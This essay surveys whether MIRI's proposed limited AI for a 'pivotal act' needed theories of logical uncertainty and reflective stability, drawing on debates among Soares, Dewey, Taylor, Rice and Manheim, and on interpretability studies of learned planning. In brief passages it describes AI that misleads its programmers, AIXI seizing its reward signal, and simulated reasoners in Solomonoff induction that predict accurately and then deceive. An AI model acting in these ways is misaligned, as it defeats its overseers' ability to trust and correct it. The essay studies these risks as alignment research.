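# Did an AI built for a pivotal act need solutions to logical uncertainty and reflective stability?

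## The pivotal act, the limited AI meant to perform it, and MIRI's research programme

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It works on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason and plan about roughly as wide a range of things as people can, and on the alignment problem, which is how to build such a system so that it does what its makers intend.

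Much of what MIRI published on the problem in the 2010s was mathematics. Its researchers asked how an ideal reasoner should treat facts it has not had time to work out, and how a program could have good grounds for trusting a smarter successor. They call this work agent foundations. It seeks a mathematical understanding of how agents reason, plan and model themselves when they are part of the world they reason about.

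Over the same years, MIRI came to favour a more limited AI. Yudkowsky had once hoped to build an AI that would look after the long-run future on humanity's behalf. By 2017, MIRI's published strategy called for an AI that would carry out a few set tasks, enough to stop anyone else's AI from causing a catastrophe, and then leave the future to people. MIRI still kept working on the mathematics, which raises the question of how much of it the more limited AI needed.

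### The pivotal act

MIRI calls the limited AI's job a pivotal act. Yudkowsky defined the term in *Pivotal act*, an entry in Arbital, the online encyclopedia where he set down much of his thinking on alignment. Formally, it is an action that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later". In practice, people use it to mean an action that advanced AI makes possible and that is large enough to end the period in which some other AI project could cause a global catastrophe.

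Yudkowsky kept the definition of a pivotal act narrow because he expected researchers to stretch it to cover whatever they were already doing. Curing cancer, proving the Riemann hypothesis and making a billion dollars on the stock market do not count, because AI developers would carry on as before and the danger would be just as great. He compares such achievements to taking a low card out of a deck, or dealing one per cent more slowly, when the deck still holds a few aces, which stand for superintelligences.

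In one of his examples of a pivotal act, an AI scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs them as software at ten thousand times normal speed, giving each of them about 27 years of working time per day. They might still fail to solve alignment, but they would no longer be working on it in a race. He also lists preventing the rise of hostile superintelligences outright, and building nanotechnology that would give its operators a direct way to achieve one of these other results.

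An AI is easy to make safe if nobody asks it to do anything important. Yudkowsky imagines one that can only output proofs of theorems people have chosen in advance, with a separate program checking every proof. This AI might be quite safe, but no one knows how to save the world by learning that a particular theorem is provable. He therefore says the central question about limited AI is which pivotal act could be done by an AI that is much safer to build because it does only that and not various other things.

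MIRI's answer was to look for a sufficient act whose AI would be easiest to align. Developers have to get each additional ability right, so they should choose the act that requires the least dangerous kinds of thinking from the AI. This may not be the mildest act. An AI that builds molecular machinery but never models human minds in detail could be a better choice than one that does something less drastic by predicting and persuading people.

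Whether any act meets both conditions is open to dispute. MIRI's staff usually gave the example of melting all the GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI. Wei Dai (2025), in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, objected that the race would restart the next day, with everyone building new GPUs. Dai, who devised one of the decision theories MIRI studied, added that Yudkowsky had a different act in mind, but suspected that it had similar problems.

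### A task AGI in place of a sovereign

The AI meant to perform a pivotal act is a task-directed AGI, or task AGI. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes this as a system that follows a series of human orders, each of which it can complete with a bounded amount of effort and resources. An order to paint one car pink qualifies, provided the system does not keep finding ways to make the car slightly pinker.

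The limited AI differs from what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a sovereign, an AI that acts on its own in pursuit of long-term goals. The sovereign MIRI had in mind would run something like coherent extrapolated volition, which means working out what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer, and then acting on the result. Nobody would give it orders, and it would presumably improve itself as far as it could.

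Yudkowsky thought a task AGI would be easier to build safely for several reasons. It can stop and ask its users when an instruction is ambiguous, if it notices the ambiguity. Its makers can limit its powers to what the task requires. The goal is also easier to convey, since describing "cure cancer" without disastrous side effects, though hard, should be easier than describing everything people value. But he also saw a moral hazard, because people who can give orders to an obedient machine face temptation for as long as they use it. On balance, he thought building a task AGI might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

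He was not certain even of that. In a comment beneath the entry, the writer, evidently Yudkowsky, gives better than even odds that the sovereign is much harder. But he also gives some probability to the sovereign being only about one per cent harder than the limited AI, because nearly all the difficulty lies in getting an AI to do anything one specifies and in making it reflectively stable. A reflectively stable agent has no wish to change its goals or its way of reasoning when it examines them. The Arbital entry accordingly includes reflective stability among the problems that a safe task AGI raises.

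Yudkowsky also advised people to consider sovereigns first, list every problem they found, and only then check which problems became easier for task AGIs. He feared that anyone who began with task AGIs would dismiss problems too early.

### What MIRI's 2017 strategy asked for

In December 2017 MIRI published its strategic reasoning as background to a fundraising appeal. MIRI (2017) worked backwards from a good long-run future. It argued that people cannot yet say with much confidence what such a future looks like, and that anyone who hurries to lock in an answer will probably get it badly wrong, so humanity needs a stable period in which to think. Humanity cannot have one while AGI carries a serious chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a few decades, which MIRI calls the acute risk period. Ending that period requires some powerful new technology, and MIRI thought the most likely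 way to get it in time was for task AGIs to automate "a reasonably small set of concrete science and engineering tasks".

Developers would therefore have to build what MIRI called a minimal aligned AGI. Some readers took this to mean a minimally aligned AGI, one whose makers had done as little safety work as they could get away with. Rob Bensinger of MIRI explained in *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* that "minimal" applies to the system's capabilities, and that developers should over-engineer it for safety and give it no more ability than the job requires.

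A commenter then asked whether a team might knowingly leave some flaw unsolved and keep the system too weak for the flaw to show. The reply, apparently also from Bensinger, was that a team that has to rely on this with its first AGI is probably "in a really bad state", and that the system should fail safely even if it turns out far more capable than anyone planned. By this reasoning, a team could not drop MIRI's theory on the ground that a weak enough machine never gets into the situations the theory is about.

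According to MIRI, success would also require a project with a lead over its rivals, good security and trustworthy leadership. Its developers would need to know which cognitive problem each part of the system was solving, and why the parts were safe and effective in combination. MIRI doubted that developers could gain this understanding after the fact under most approaches to AGI without years of delay, so it wanted leading developers to steer early towards designs that people can understand and align. MIRI's own research was an attempt to clear up its confusion about which designs those are.

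The mathematics was thus meant to support the pivotal act rather indirectly. Under MIRI's strategy, better theory would help people recognise designs they could understand, and that understanding would make the task AGI safe. MIRI does not claim in the strategy that the machine would have to run an algorithm from one of its papers.

### The 2014 technical agenda

Most of the mathematics goes back to a 2014 research agenda by two MIRI researchers, Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein, titled *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. It divided the alignment problem into three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues whatever goals it has been given; building an agent that lets its programmers correct it, since they are sure to make mistakes; and specifying goals worth pursuing.

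MIRI called its work on making an AI pursue its goals reliably "highly reliable agent design" (HRAD), and divided it into four topics. Realistic world-models is the study of how an agent that is physically part of the world can learn about it and identify the things in it that its goals refer to. Decision theory is the study of what makes an action the best one available. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows but take too much computation to work out. For example, someone with the full blueprint of a complicated machine may still not know where a ball dropped into it will come out. Vingean reflection, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, is reasoning about an agent whose particular actions one cannot predict, such as a smarter successor.

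Soares and Fallenstein wanted problems that researchers could start on at once, that few others were studying, that bear on aligned systems in particular, and that people cannot safely leave to an AI. A problem's place on their list is therefore weak evidence that a safe system needs it solved. They left out program verification mainly because an active community was already working on it, even though they thought it "absolutely crucial" for extremely reliable software, so a topic's absence is no evidence that a safe system can do without it.

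They also made a stronger claim, proposing to concentrate on parts of the problem where better understanding is necessary "to construct a minimal reliable generally intelligent system". Such a system sounds something like the later task AGI.

### Which came first

The record does not clearly show that MIRI drew up its problems for a sovereign in 2014 and then changed its target in 2016. In the discussion of Wei Dai's essay, one participant, apparently Eli Tyre, recalled a deliberate switch around 2016 but was not confident of the date. Dai then had an AI search tool compile a chronology and concluded from it that Yudkowsky had changed his mind in 2014 or 2015. An AI-written chronology is weak evidence, and its firmest item is that Yudkowsky created the Arbital entry on task AGI on 9 June 2015.

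MIRI's own documents suggest a gradual change. The agenda carries a 2014 report number, but the version in circulation cites papers from 2015, so MIRI must have revised it and may have added the phrase about a minimal system then. The full argument for a task AGI appears in the appeal of December 2017. It seems safest to conclude that MIRI listed the problems before it declared the pivotal-act machine its aim, and that the idea of starting with a modest system was in the agenda early on, possibly from the beginning.

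The two modest systems have different jobs, however. Soares and Fallenstein wanted theirs to be trustworthy enough to take over part of the work of designing smarter and safer systems, which obviously requires it to reason about agents smarter than itself. The task AGI of 2017 has to complete some engineering and stop, and it is much less obvious that it would ever need to reason about such agents.

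MIRI continued its work on agent foundations after it moved from the sovereign to the task AGI. In 2016 it added a second agenda, on machine-learning systems, and in 2017 it reported recent work on decision theory and world-models, including further results on logical uncertainty. Issa Rice, a commenter on Bensinger's post who credited the point to Wei Dai, said that MIRI had not published an explanation for the move. Such an explanation might have clarified which of the 2014 problems still had to be solved for a task AGI.

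### Who was to build it

Accounts also differ on whether MIRI meant to build the AI itself. In October 2013 Yudkowsky told Holden Karnofsky, who later led the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, that civilisation was not handling the problem, "so our mission: just go do it" (MIRI, 2014). Bensinger, however, says that MIRI was "not trying to develop AGI" and that the steps in its 2017 strategy describe what would be least surprising in a world where things go well.

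The argument resumed in 2025, when Wei Dai initially described MIRI's plan of around 2013 as building a Friendly AI "to take over the world". Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected. From about a decade of regular contact with MIRI's researchers, he had understood that the plan was to make technical progress, build a public research field and make decision-makers saner. He saw an enormous difference between seizing the world and advising whoever builds AGI on what to do with it. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, remembered staff discussing possible pivotal acts in person. When she suggested using AI to make billions of dollars, they told her the act had to be much bigger. But she thought it was unclear how far MIRI expected to act on its own. Dai softened his wording to "world-altering" and guessed that people at MIRI had held different intentions, with Yudkowsky the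 most eager to help build the AI.

The evidence does not settle whether MIRI meant to build an AGI itself or do research for others to use, and the answer has some bearing on how useful its mathematics would be. A group that builds its own AGI can choose a design to which its theorems apply. If others build it using different methods, the theorems help only to the extent that they carry over to those methods or lead the builders to change course. MIRI has since moved away from both roles. It reported in 2024 that it had put policy and public communication ahead of technical research the year before and begun to press for an international halt.

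It remains to check, as Yudkowsky recommended, whether someone building a task AGI for one pivotal act would first need solutions to logical uncertainty and reflective stability, or to the other problems on the 2014 list. They might need them to make the system capable enough for the job or to make it safe. Soares and Fallenstein allowed that developers might reach superintelligence with heuristics nobody properly understands, but doubted that anyone could then align the result.

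## What it means to say a result was required

A person who says that safe AI requires a theory of logical uncertainty could mean any of four things.

In the most literal sense, a result is required if the AI must run the theory as part of its own program. For example, if its makers let it rewrite its code only when it can prove that the new version is safe, it needs a working proof system, so an error in the logic would be part of the AI itself.

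People can also use a theory to support a guarantee that a system is safe, without building the theory into the system. For example, when several processes in a program share the same data, they tend either to overwrite each other's work or to wait for each other forever. Programmers can use temporal logic to state exactly what they want, such as that any process that asks for a resource eventually gets it, and then check the program against that statement, even though the program itself doesn't use temporal logic.

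Or the designers may need to understand a subject to avoid bad choices early on. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, and a chess move does not. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of all possible continuations. No computer can build the whole tree, but a programmer who knows about it can explain what a practical shortcut approximates.

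In the weakest sense, calling a result "required" means only that it improves the odds of success. A possible example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, reported in *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work* (2017) that two machine-learning researchers had told him AIXI was a useful source of inspiration. They could presumably have done their research without it.

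Any of these could apply to making an AI capable or to making it safe.

### How MIRI put it

MIRI's strongest wording is in *MIRI's New Technical Research Agenda* (2015), a guest post on the Future of Life Institute's site, which credits it to Soares and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director. It presents the agenda's problems as ones that "must be solved" before anyone can build reliably aligned smarter-than-human AI. But the agenda also covered correctable agents and the choice of goals, so the claim is not specific to logical uncertainty or Vingean reflection.

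In the agenda, Soares and Fallenstein mostly say that their research would make alignment easier. They do believe that an aligned system has "theoretical prerequisites" that a misaligned one lacks, and they call it vitally important that an AI's reasoning under logical uncertainty be trustworthy. That last requirement applies to the AI. They also say that meeting it takes a better theory, but this is a separate claim about what the AI's builders need, and it is much easier to doubt.

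They did not expect developers to implement the theory directly. They thought a general account of reliable decision-making would be useful even if it were too idealised to run, because designers could use its concepts to invent and judge practical methods. Bensinger wrote more bluntly in *Comment on decision theory* (2018) that MIRI was studying decision theory because its puzzles are gaps in what people understand about good reasoning, not to make AGI systems "decision-theoretic".

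The name of the programme may have encouraged the literal reading. MIRI first published its agenda as *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. In a 2016 update to *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), it said it was renaming the agenda "Agent Foundations" to distinguish it from its new machine learning agenda. Bensinger later thought that "agency foundations" might have been better. He said that developers almost certainly do not want their first AGI to be an agent in every sense of the word, but want to understand the components of agency, such as planning, self-modelling and optimisation. He thought they should put off building an open-ended optimiser until they have had plenty of practice with limited systems. On this view, a task AGI can be safe without resembling the ideal agents in MIRI's papers.

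Yudkowsky did expect some of the mathematics to end up in a real system. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) reproduces a 2016 passage in which he predicted that techniques people could adapt for a safe AI would have very simple cores, perhaps three paragraphs long, and that the complicated parts would not carry over. He thought most of the benefit would come from stating problems crisply enough for people to see that they are unsolved.

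### Soares's reply to Dewey

Dewey had talked with MIRI's researchers for years about why they valued highly reliable agent design (HRAD), and had often come away without a crisp answer. He and others at Open Philanthropy spent more than a hundred hours trying to write down detailed arguments for it. They found the results unpersuasive and not very faithful to MIRI's views, so Dewey fell back on a simple argument:

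1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and with many plausible systems people will be unable to intervene past a certain point.
2. Designers who lack a satisfying description of how an AI should reason and make decisions will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes are likely to cause catastrophic misalignment.
4. Designers without such a description are therefore likely to cause a catastrophe.

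In the comments, Soares called this a decent summary but reworded the third step. He believed that designers can make many mistakes early on that look small but leave the resulting system extremely hard to align. He compared them to a decision from the early 1970s, when the designers of the programming language C marked the end of a piece of text with a zero byte instead of storing its length at the beginning. A program that misjudges where the text ends can read or overwrite other parts of memory, and the decision is still a major source of security flaws.

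Soares did not think an AGI's code had to be bug-free or proven safe before it was worth running. He thought a serious flaw would most likely stop the system from working, or might make it so obviously misaligned that its developers would know not to use it. If a careful team asked him how its project would fail, he would say that the team would probably either be unable to build AGI at all, or see that its AGI was misaligned and be unable to fix it in a reasonable time.

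This argument is quite different from Dewey's. If ignorance usually leaves a careful team stuck, a catastrophe requires some further cause, such as a less careful rival finishing first. The theory is then necessary only because time is short, since a team with no deadline might eventually learn by trial and error what it hadn't worked out beforehand. A project meant to perform a pivotal act has a deadline because it must finish before its rivals cause a disaster.

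Soares also said that MIRI had no particular disaster in mind when it chose to study logical uncertainty. Any system that reasons realistically about the physical world must cope with facts it has not had time to deduce as well as facts it has not observed. He expected that a broad understanding of how the system does this would help people direct its work towards the goals they intended, and he doubted that a team could improvise that understanding late in development.

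Dewey asked which foreseeable failures any of the HRAD topics would address. Soares gave three that MIRI expects. An AI may pursue extreme solutions at the edge of what its instructions allow. Its goal may match the intended one while the AI is weak but diverge from it as the AI grows stronger. Or the AI may have an incentive to mislead its programmers. Soares did not match these failures to particular HRAD problems. He expected the research to help with all of them "in a gestalt way", by making the first AGI systems easier to understand.

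Soares's case is therefore about what designers need to understand. The premise that every realistic system reasons under logical uncertainty does little to show that designers need a theory of it. People estimate the answers to sums they have not finished, and Dewey pointed out that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, in effect does the same when it judges a position without searching every continuation. Neither needed a finished theory to do this. It is still unclear whether designers need one to make such reasoning safe. That is hard to test because the benefit would be spread over many kinds of failure, so if an AI project went wrong, nobody could easily trace the failure to one missing theorem.

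### The rocket analogy

Yudkowsky gave the best-known defence of the indirect approach in *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), a dialogue set in a world that has aeroplanes but no theory of orbits. Beth, who works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, says that nobody knows how to get a rocket to the Moon. Alfonso thinks the pilot can point the nose at the Moon and steer.

Beth's institute is trying to work out how to fire an ideal cannonball around a perfectly round, airless Earth so that it keeps returning to its starting point. She calls this the "tiling positions" problem, an allusion to MIRI's work on tiling agents, which approve successors of their own kind. Her colleagues are also studying "logical undiscreteness", a play on logical uncertainty. They are inventing calculus as they try to get from a changing acceleration to a changing position by adding up ever smaller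 vectors.

Alfonso objects that nobody will fire a spaceplane out of a cannon, and that no pilot will run short of tiny vectors. Beth agrees. She works on the cannonball problem because anyone who could land a rocket on the Moon would find it easy, so it is alarming that her institute cannot solve it. Failing to solve it suggests that people don't understand enough to launch, but they could solve it with a trick that works only for cannonballs and still miss the Moon. Beth admits that she may have picked the wrong questions.

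She is much less tentative about the need for understanding. She says she is trying to raise the chance of success from roughly zero, not from 99 per cent to 100. She gives almost no chance to a plan that merely sounds as if it might work, and perhaps 85 per cent to one that seems certain to work under good conditions. She asks for an account of a simplified rocket that is definite enough for other people to find the mistake in it, not for proof that a real rocket will arrive.

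Beth thinks some rigorous understanding is necessary in practice, though no particular theorem is. The analogy makes this position clear but gives little independent reason to accept it for AI, since readers already know that Moon flight depends on calculus and gravitation. MIRI uses the same cannonball example in *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, and admits that the right preliminary research is easy to identify in hindsight. *An extended rocket alignment analogy* adds that rocket engineers starting in 1400 would also have lacked chemistry, materials science and precision engineering. How strongly the analogy favours mathematics therefore depends on what knowledge AI researchers lack.

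Whether a result was required also depends on whether developers can correct their mistakes as they go. In "The Rocket Alignment Problem", Alfonso plans to steer, and Beth replies that his fins may stop working once the rocket is high enough. The corresponding claim is that developers won't be able to correct a badly aimed AI once it is capable enough. If they can correct it, they have much less need to get the theory right first.

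### A strong claim about odds

Dewey understood at least Soares and Yudkowsky to believe that advanced AI would very probably cause catastrophic harm without significant progress on many HRAD problems. They gave some probability to another approach making HRAD unnecessary, though they knew of none. Dewey disagreed and gave mature HRAD research only about a 10 per cent chance of helping significantly.

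Let H be significant progress on many HRAD problems, and C a catastrophe caused by advanced AI. Dewey describes the belief that P(C | not H), the probability of a catastrophe without that progress, is very high. If H were logically necessary for safety, that probability would be exactly 1. Soares and Yudkowsky put it lower because they allowed for approaches nobody had found yet, so a promising alternative should have changed their minds somewhat. Their belief also doesn't determine P(C | H), so they could think HRAD indispensable in practice and still expect a catastrophe after it succeeded.

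H also covers many problems together. A safe AI project might need progress on much of HRAD without needing any single result, just as a student may have to pass most of her exams but no particular one. So even if Soares and Yudkowsky were right, it would not follow that someone had to solve logical uncertainty, or reflective stability, before building a task AGI.

### Rice and Manheim's four cases

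People defended HRAD for different reasons, which was part of the trouble. Rice and Manheim sorted these reasons into four cases, which match the four meanings of "required" fairly well.

The most modest case for HRAD, incidental utility, is that it teaches people something relevant to safety, whether or not other research would teach them more. Wei Dai made this case for decision theory, which he thought could reveal how a flawed decision procedure might make an AI fail. The claim is that the research improves the odds, but it might also worsen them if it helps people build powerful AI sooner and leaves less time for alignment. Dai raised this objection too, and gave it as a reason for no longer working on decision theory.

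Most of what MIRI's staff wrote fits the case for deconfusion, MIRI's word for research that lets people think clearly about a subject. On this view, designers need to understand agency before they have any hope of aligning an AI, but they may not need a precise theory of it. Abram Demski of MIRI doubted that there is one true rationality or one true decision theory. He worked on agent foundations anyway, because safety work seemed "fairly hopeless" to him while people were still so confused.

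Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, replied that people might clear up the confusion in other ways, such as research on machine learning. Rohin Shah objected that an imprecise theory is of little use for conclusions several steps removed from it. Rice and Manheim call a theory precise if people can build on it through at least two levels of abstraction, and imprecise if only through one. Researchers would first have to use a theory of ideal agents to learn something about machine learning, then use that to reach conclusions about a future AGI. Shah expected MIRI's theories to be too imprecise for this.

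Precise specification is the hope of finding a theory exact enough to build an AI from the ground up, so that its makers know how it reasons and why it is safe. The theory would support the safety guarantee, and since the design would come from the theory, the machine might well run some version of it. Demski expected that people would eventually be able to build agents this way, though he was not necessarily claiming to work towards it. Some critics think no such theory exists. Taylor, for instance, reported that Paul Christiano, who developed a rival approach to alignment, expected the details of good reasoning to be messy. Dewey thought that even if the theory existed, it might be too demanding to apply to a practical system.

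Prediction is more ambitious still. It requires a theory that lets people predict roughly how any AI will behave, including one that developers trained without understanding how it works. They would use the theory to check the AI from outside, somewhat as programmers use temporal logic. A commenter on Dewey's essay suggested that comparison for HRAD in general, and guessed that HRAD would likewise describe only part of a system. Researchers can already draw some conclusions of this kind from idealised models. *Modeling versus Implementation* gives the example of AIXI, which would probably seize control of its own reward signal. This warning concerns a type of agent, and it comes from a model that nobody could run in full.

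Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had made the case for prediction, although John Wentworth, who works on AI safety outside MIRI, was aiming for a predictive theory. The objections to precise specification also apply to prediction. In addition, no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour, so a usable theory would have to give only rough predictions or cover only certain kinds of AI.

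Rice and Manheim express the difference between these last two cases in logical notation. Let P(x) mean that people can satisfactorily understand and predict how an AI system x will act. Precise specification requires a theory that makes P(x) true of at least one advanced system (∃x P(x)), while prediction requires one that makes it true of all of them (∀x P(x)).

A pivotal act requires something in between. P(x) has to hold for the system people actually run, and that system has to be capable of the act. A theory that made one design fully understandable would not help if that design were too weak or if a rival finished a different one first. A theory of prediction would let a team examine the rival's AI as well as its own.

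Rice and Manheim give every case except incidental utility the same conclusion, that people cannot align smarter-than-human AI without HRAD. This goes further than the view Dewey attributed to Soares and Yudkowsky. Rice and Manheim's closing summary is more careful. There, the argument for HRAD also depends on machine learning safety research being unlikely to succeed, which makes the need for HRAD conditional on an alternative failing, much as Soares and Yudkowsky had left it.

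Unlike the four cases, Jessica Taylor's argument is specifically about a limited AI. She argued that an AI capable of a pivotal act would need reasoning that its designers understand.

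## The argument that a pivotal-act AI needs understood reasoning

Taylor wrote her argument down in early 2017, after discussing it with Soares and Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician at Oxford. MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) described it as the key motivations for highly reliable agent design, but Taylor presented it as her understanding of some of those motivations.

### Reasoning that designers understand and reasoning they don't

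Taylor distinguishes an AI system's top-level reasoning from its subsystem reasoning. Top-level reasoning is the reasoning its designers understand, usually because they wrote the algorithm. Subsystem reasoning arises from that algorithm, and by default the designers do not understand it as an algorithm.

AlphaGo has both kinds of reasoning. Its designers wrote the top-level reasoning, which includes Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that explores possible continuations of a game and concentrates on the promising ones. It also includes the rules by which the program plays against itself and adjusts its neural networks. One of these networks, the policy network, suggests moves for a given position. The designers know how they trained it but not how it arrives at a suggestion. Taylor guessed that it might make some sort of prediction of where each move leads.

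Her more worrying example is Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal of prediction that would need unlimited computing power. It treats every computer program as a hypothesis about what is producing the data. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−n), so shorter programs count for more, and a program loses all its weight when its output contradicts the data. The probability that the next bit is a 1 is the share of the remaining weight on programs that predict a 1.

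Although every part of that recipe is understood, one of the short programs may simulate a whole world in which intelligent beings evolve. If those beings worked out that somebody was using their world to make predictions, they could supply accurate ones until they had a lot of influence, and then a false one when it suited them. Taylor thought that reasoners of this kind would come to dominate Solomonoff induction. She expected much the same of a program that breeds policies for playing video games. Given enough computation, the winning policies would do the planning, and the designers would understand how the policies were bred but not how they planned.

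A subsystem in this sense can be as large as an entire trained neural network, if its makers understand only how it was trained. The label depends on what people know, so it may no longer apply if somebody works out how the network reasons.

### The five steps

The argument is about what Taylor calls good consequentialist reasoning. Consequentialist reasoning means choosing actions by predicting their effects and comparing the outcomes, which a chess program does within a game. People do it well by comparison with the AI of 2017. They can predict how a situation involving other people will develop over the medium term, carry out plans that take years, acquire skills or money because these will be useful later, and think through how to write a program. Taylor's argument then runs as follows:

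1. The first AI systems capable of a pivotal act will use good consequentialist reasoning.
2. If AI development continues on its default path, this reasoning will not appear at the top level.
3. It will therefore arise in subsystems that the designers don't understand.
4. Reasoning that arises this way will probably come with a goal that is in some sense random, and so at odds with human interests.
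5. The first AI systems capable of a pivotal act will therefore have the wrong goals and cause a catastrophe.

Cotton-Barratt accepted the third step, which follows from the first two. He pointed out that the last step also assumes the system is powerful enough for its wrong goals to cause a catastrophe. Someone, apparently Taylor, replied that any system capable of a pivotal act would be that powerful. Cotton-Barratt was not fully persuaded, because an AI might be able to stabilise the world before any AI could destroy it, or there might be many systems, none of which could perform a pivotal act alone. The person replying granted that the idea of a pivotal act mostly makes sense if one project gets far ahead of the rest.

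Even if developers put good reasoning at the top level, they would still have to direct it toward the right objective. Taylor said that highly reliable agent design does not address the whole alignment problem.

Soares disagreed with her wording of one of MIRI's intuitions, that there is a small core of good reasoning that is important for AI capabilities. He thought that good reasoning has a short description, and that people who understand it will be better able to build an AI that reasons in "transparent boxes rather than black boxes". As in the 2014 agenda, he expected that developers could build a very powerful AI without this understanding but would find it much harder to align.

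Soares added that he would be noticeably less worried if capability did require the understanding, presumably because nobody could then build a dangerous AI without first learning much of what they needed to make it safe. Taylor asked whether he would accept that the core has to appear somewhere in any highly capable system, whether or not anyone understands it. He found this plausible, but his argument didn't depend on it. So in Soares's version of the argument, an AI built without MIRI's theory might be capable of a pivotal act, and the purpose of the theory is to make the AI safe.

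### Leaving the planning to people

One way to avoid the conclusion is to build an AI that is not a good consequentialist reasoner. People would decide what to do and in what order, using limited AI systems as tools. Taylor saw two drawbacks, which were that this might take a great deal of human labour and that people might plan much less well than a superintelligent AI. A team that worked this way could lose to one that let its AI plan. The proposal therefore works only if pivotal acts require little general planning from the AI, or if developers coordinate enough for a slower method to remain viable.

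Cotton-Barratt doubted this first step more than the others. He thought the first AI capable of a pivotal act would probably reason about consequences only within certain domains, as AlphaGo reasons about moves but has no conception of the physical world. He admitted that some domains might be broad enough for a misbehaving system to do a lot of damage. The reply to him also expressed some scepticism about the step. It framed the question as how much of a competitive edge general planning gives a project, and how much of an edge a careful project might have for other reasons, such as more money.

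Yudkowsky has argued that abilities are harder to separate than the tool proposal requires. In a 2021 exchange with Richard Ngo, he said that nobody can build a system that drives red cars very well but can't drive blue ones. He thought that people prove theorems using many of the same abilities they use to make tools and manipulate each other. He allowed that an AI might prove a single theorem slightly beyond human reach by combining a huge number of shallow patterns with a deep search. But he knew of no pivotal act that such an AI could perform, just as he had known of none for the theorem prover he imagined earlier. His disagreement with the advocates of tools is therefore partly about which acts would suffice, and nobody has a list of those acts.

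Another commenter on Taylor's argument asked why it needs the first step, since narrow or clumsy planning could also arise in an opaque subsystem and serve the wrong goal. This seems right, so using tools reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. A tool that plans only within one domain has fewer ways to do harm, but its makers need a way to know that its planning stays there.

### Whether the designers' algorithms stay in charge

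The next hope is that good reasoning will develop at the top level without MIRI's help. This hope had some support in 2017. Taylor thought that the designers' own algorithms explained most of the planning in existing AI systems, and that tree search and self-play accounted for most of AlphaGo's performance. AlphaGo already handled some logical uncertainty without a formal theory, and perhaps later algorithms would handle more of it in an equally well-understood way.

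Taylor countered that nobody had a theory of good reasoning, even in principle, and that theory usually comes after practice. She reported a strong intuition at MIRI that tacit know-how would not be enough, and said she was somewhat confused about the details. A commenter agreed that learned reasoning would outdo designed reasoning, but for a different reason. He expected AI systems to get better at improving their own algorithms, and he thought the result would be a collection of hacks with no simple description.

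Researchers have since looked inside trained networks for planning that nobody programmed. The work closest to Taylor's AlphaGo example is on chess. Jenner and colleagues reported in 2024 that a chess policy network had learned to look ahead, and *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extends their analysis to longer lines of play and alternative moves. This work supports Taylor's guess about what such a network might be doing.

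The most detailed evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can make the level unsolvable with one wrong push. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent with no built-in model of the game or search procedure. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read from the network's internal state whether the agent would later push a box off a given square, and in which direction. Together, the readings formed routes from boxes to targets. The agent extended these routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and gave up routes that turned out to be blocked. The researchers could steer the agent by editing the routes inside the network.

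This fairly directly supports the middle of Taylor's argument, since training produced a planner that the designers had not built in. Bush and colleagues also note that agents of this design outperform MuZero at Sokoban. MuZero is a DeepMind system that plans with a tree search its designers wrote, so learned planning did better than designed planning in this one game.

But Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later showed, in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, how a network of the same design stores its plan. Its memory consists of 96 grids, or channels, each the shape of the board, and they found that 59 of these carry the plan. High activation on a square in one of these channels means, for instance, that a box there will move to the right. Erasing the stored contents of the 59 channels reduced the share of levels the agent solved by 57.6 per cent, while erasing the other 37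 reduced it by 10.5 per cent.

The researchers then found the weights that extend a route one square at a time and the ones that cut it back from an obstacle. When they strengthened the route-extending weights by a factor of 1.4, an agent trained on 10-by-10 boards solved a 40-by-40 level. This would have been hard to achieve if they had badly misunderstood the mechanism.

So people can come to understand subsystem reasoning, at least in part, after training. This is consistent with Taylor's definition, since Taylor says only that designers don't understand such reasoning by default. It is unclear how far the method extends, because the network plays one game, its memory has the same layout as the board, and the researchers still could not label 21 channels.

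Language models are larger and harder to interpret. Anthropic researchers led by Lindsey gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. They found that the model had an internal representation of "rabbit" before it wrote the second line, and that changing this representation changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) built on this result to define planning in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. Under their definition, a model plans only if an internal representation of a later word causes it both to produce that word and to write a context that fits the word.

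They tested the definition on sentences such as one describing a person who handles financial records. A model that is going to write "accountant" must first write "an". Among the Qwen-3 models whose internals they studied, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, did this reliably. It did worse when they switched off its representation of the planned word. When writing couplets, the models often picked a rhyme early but seldom shaped the line to fit it.

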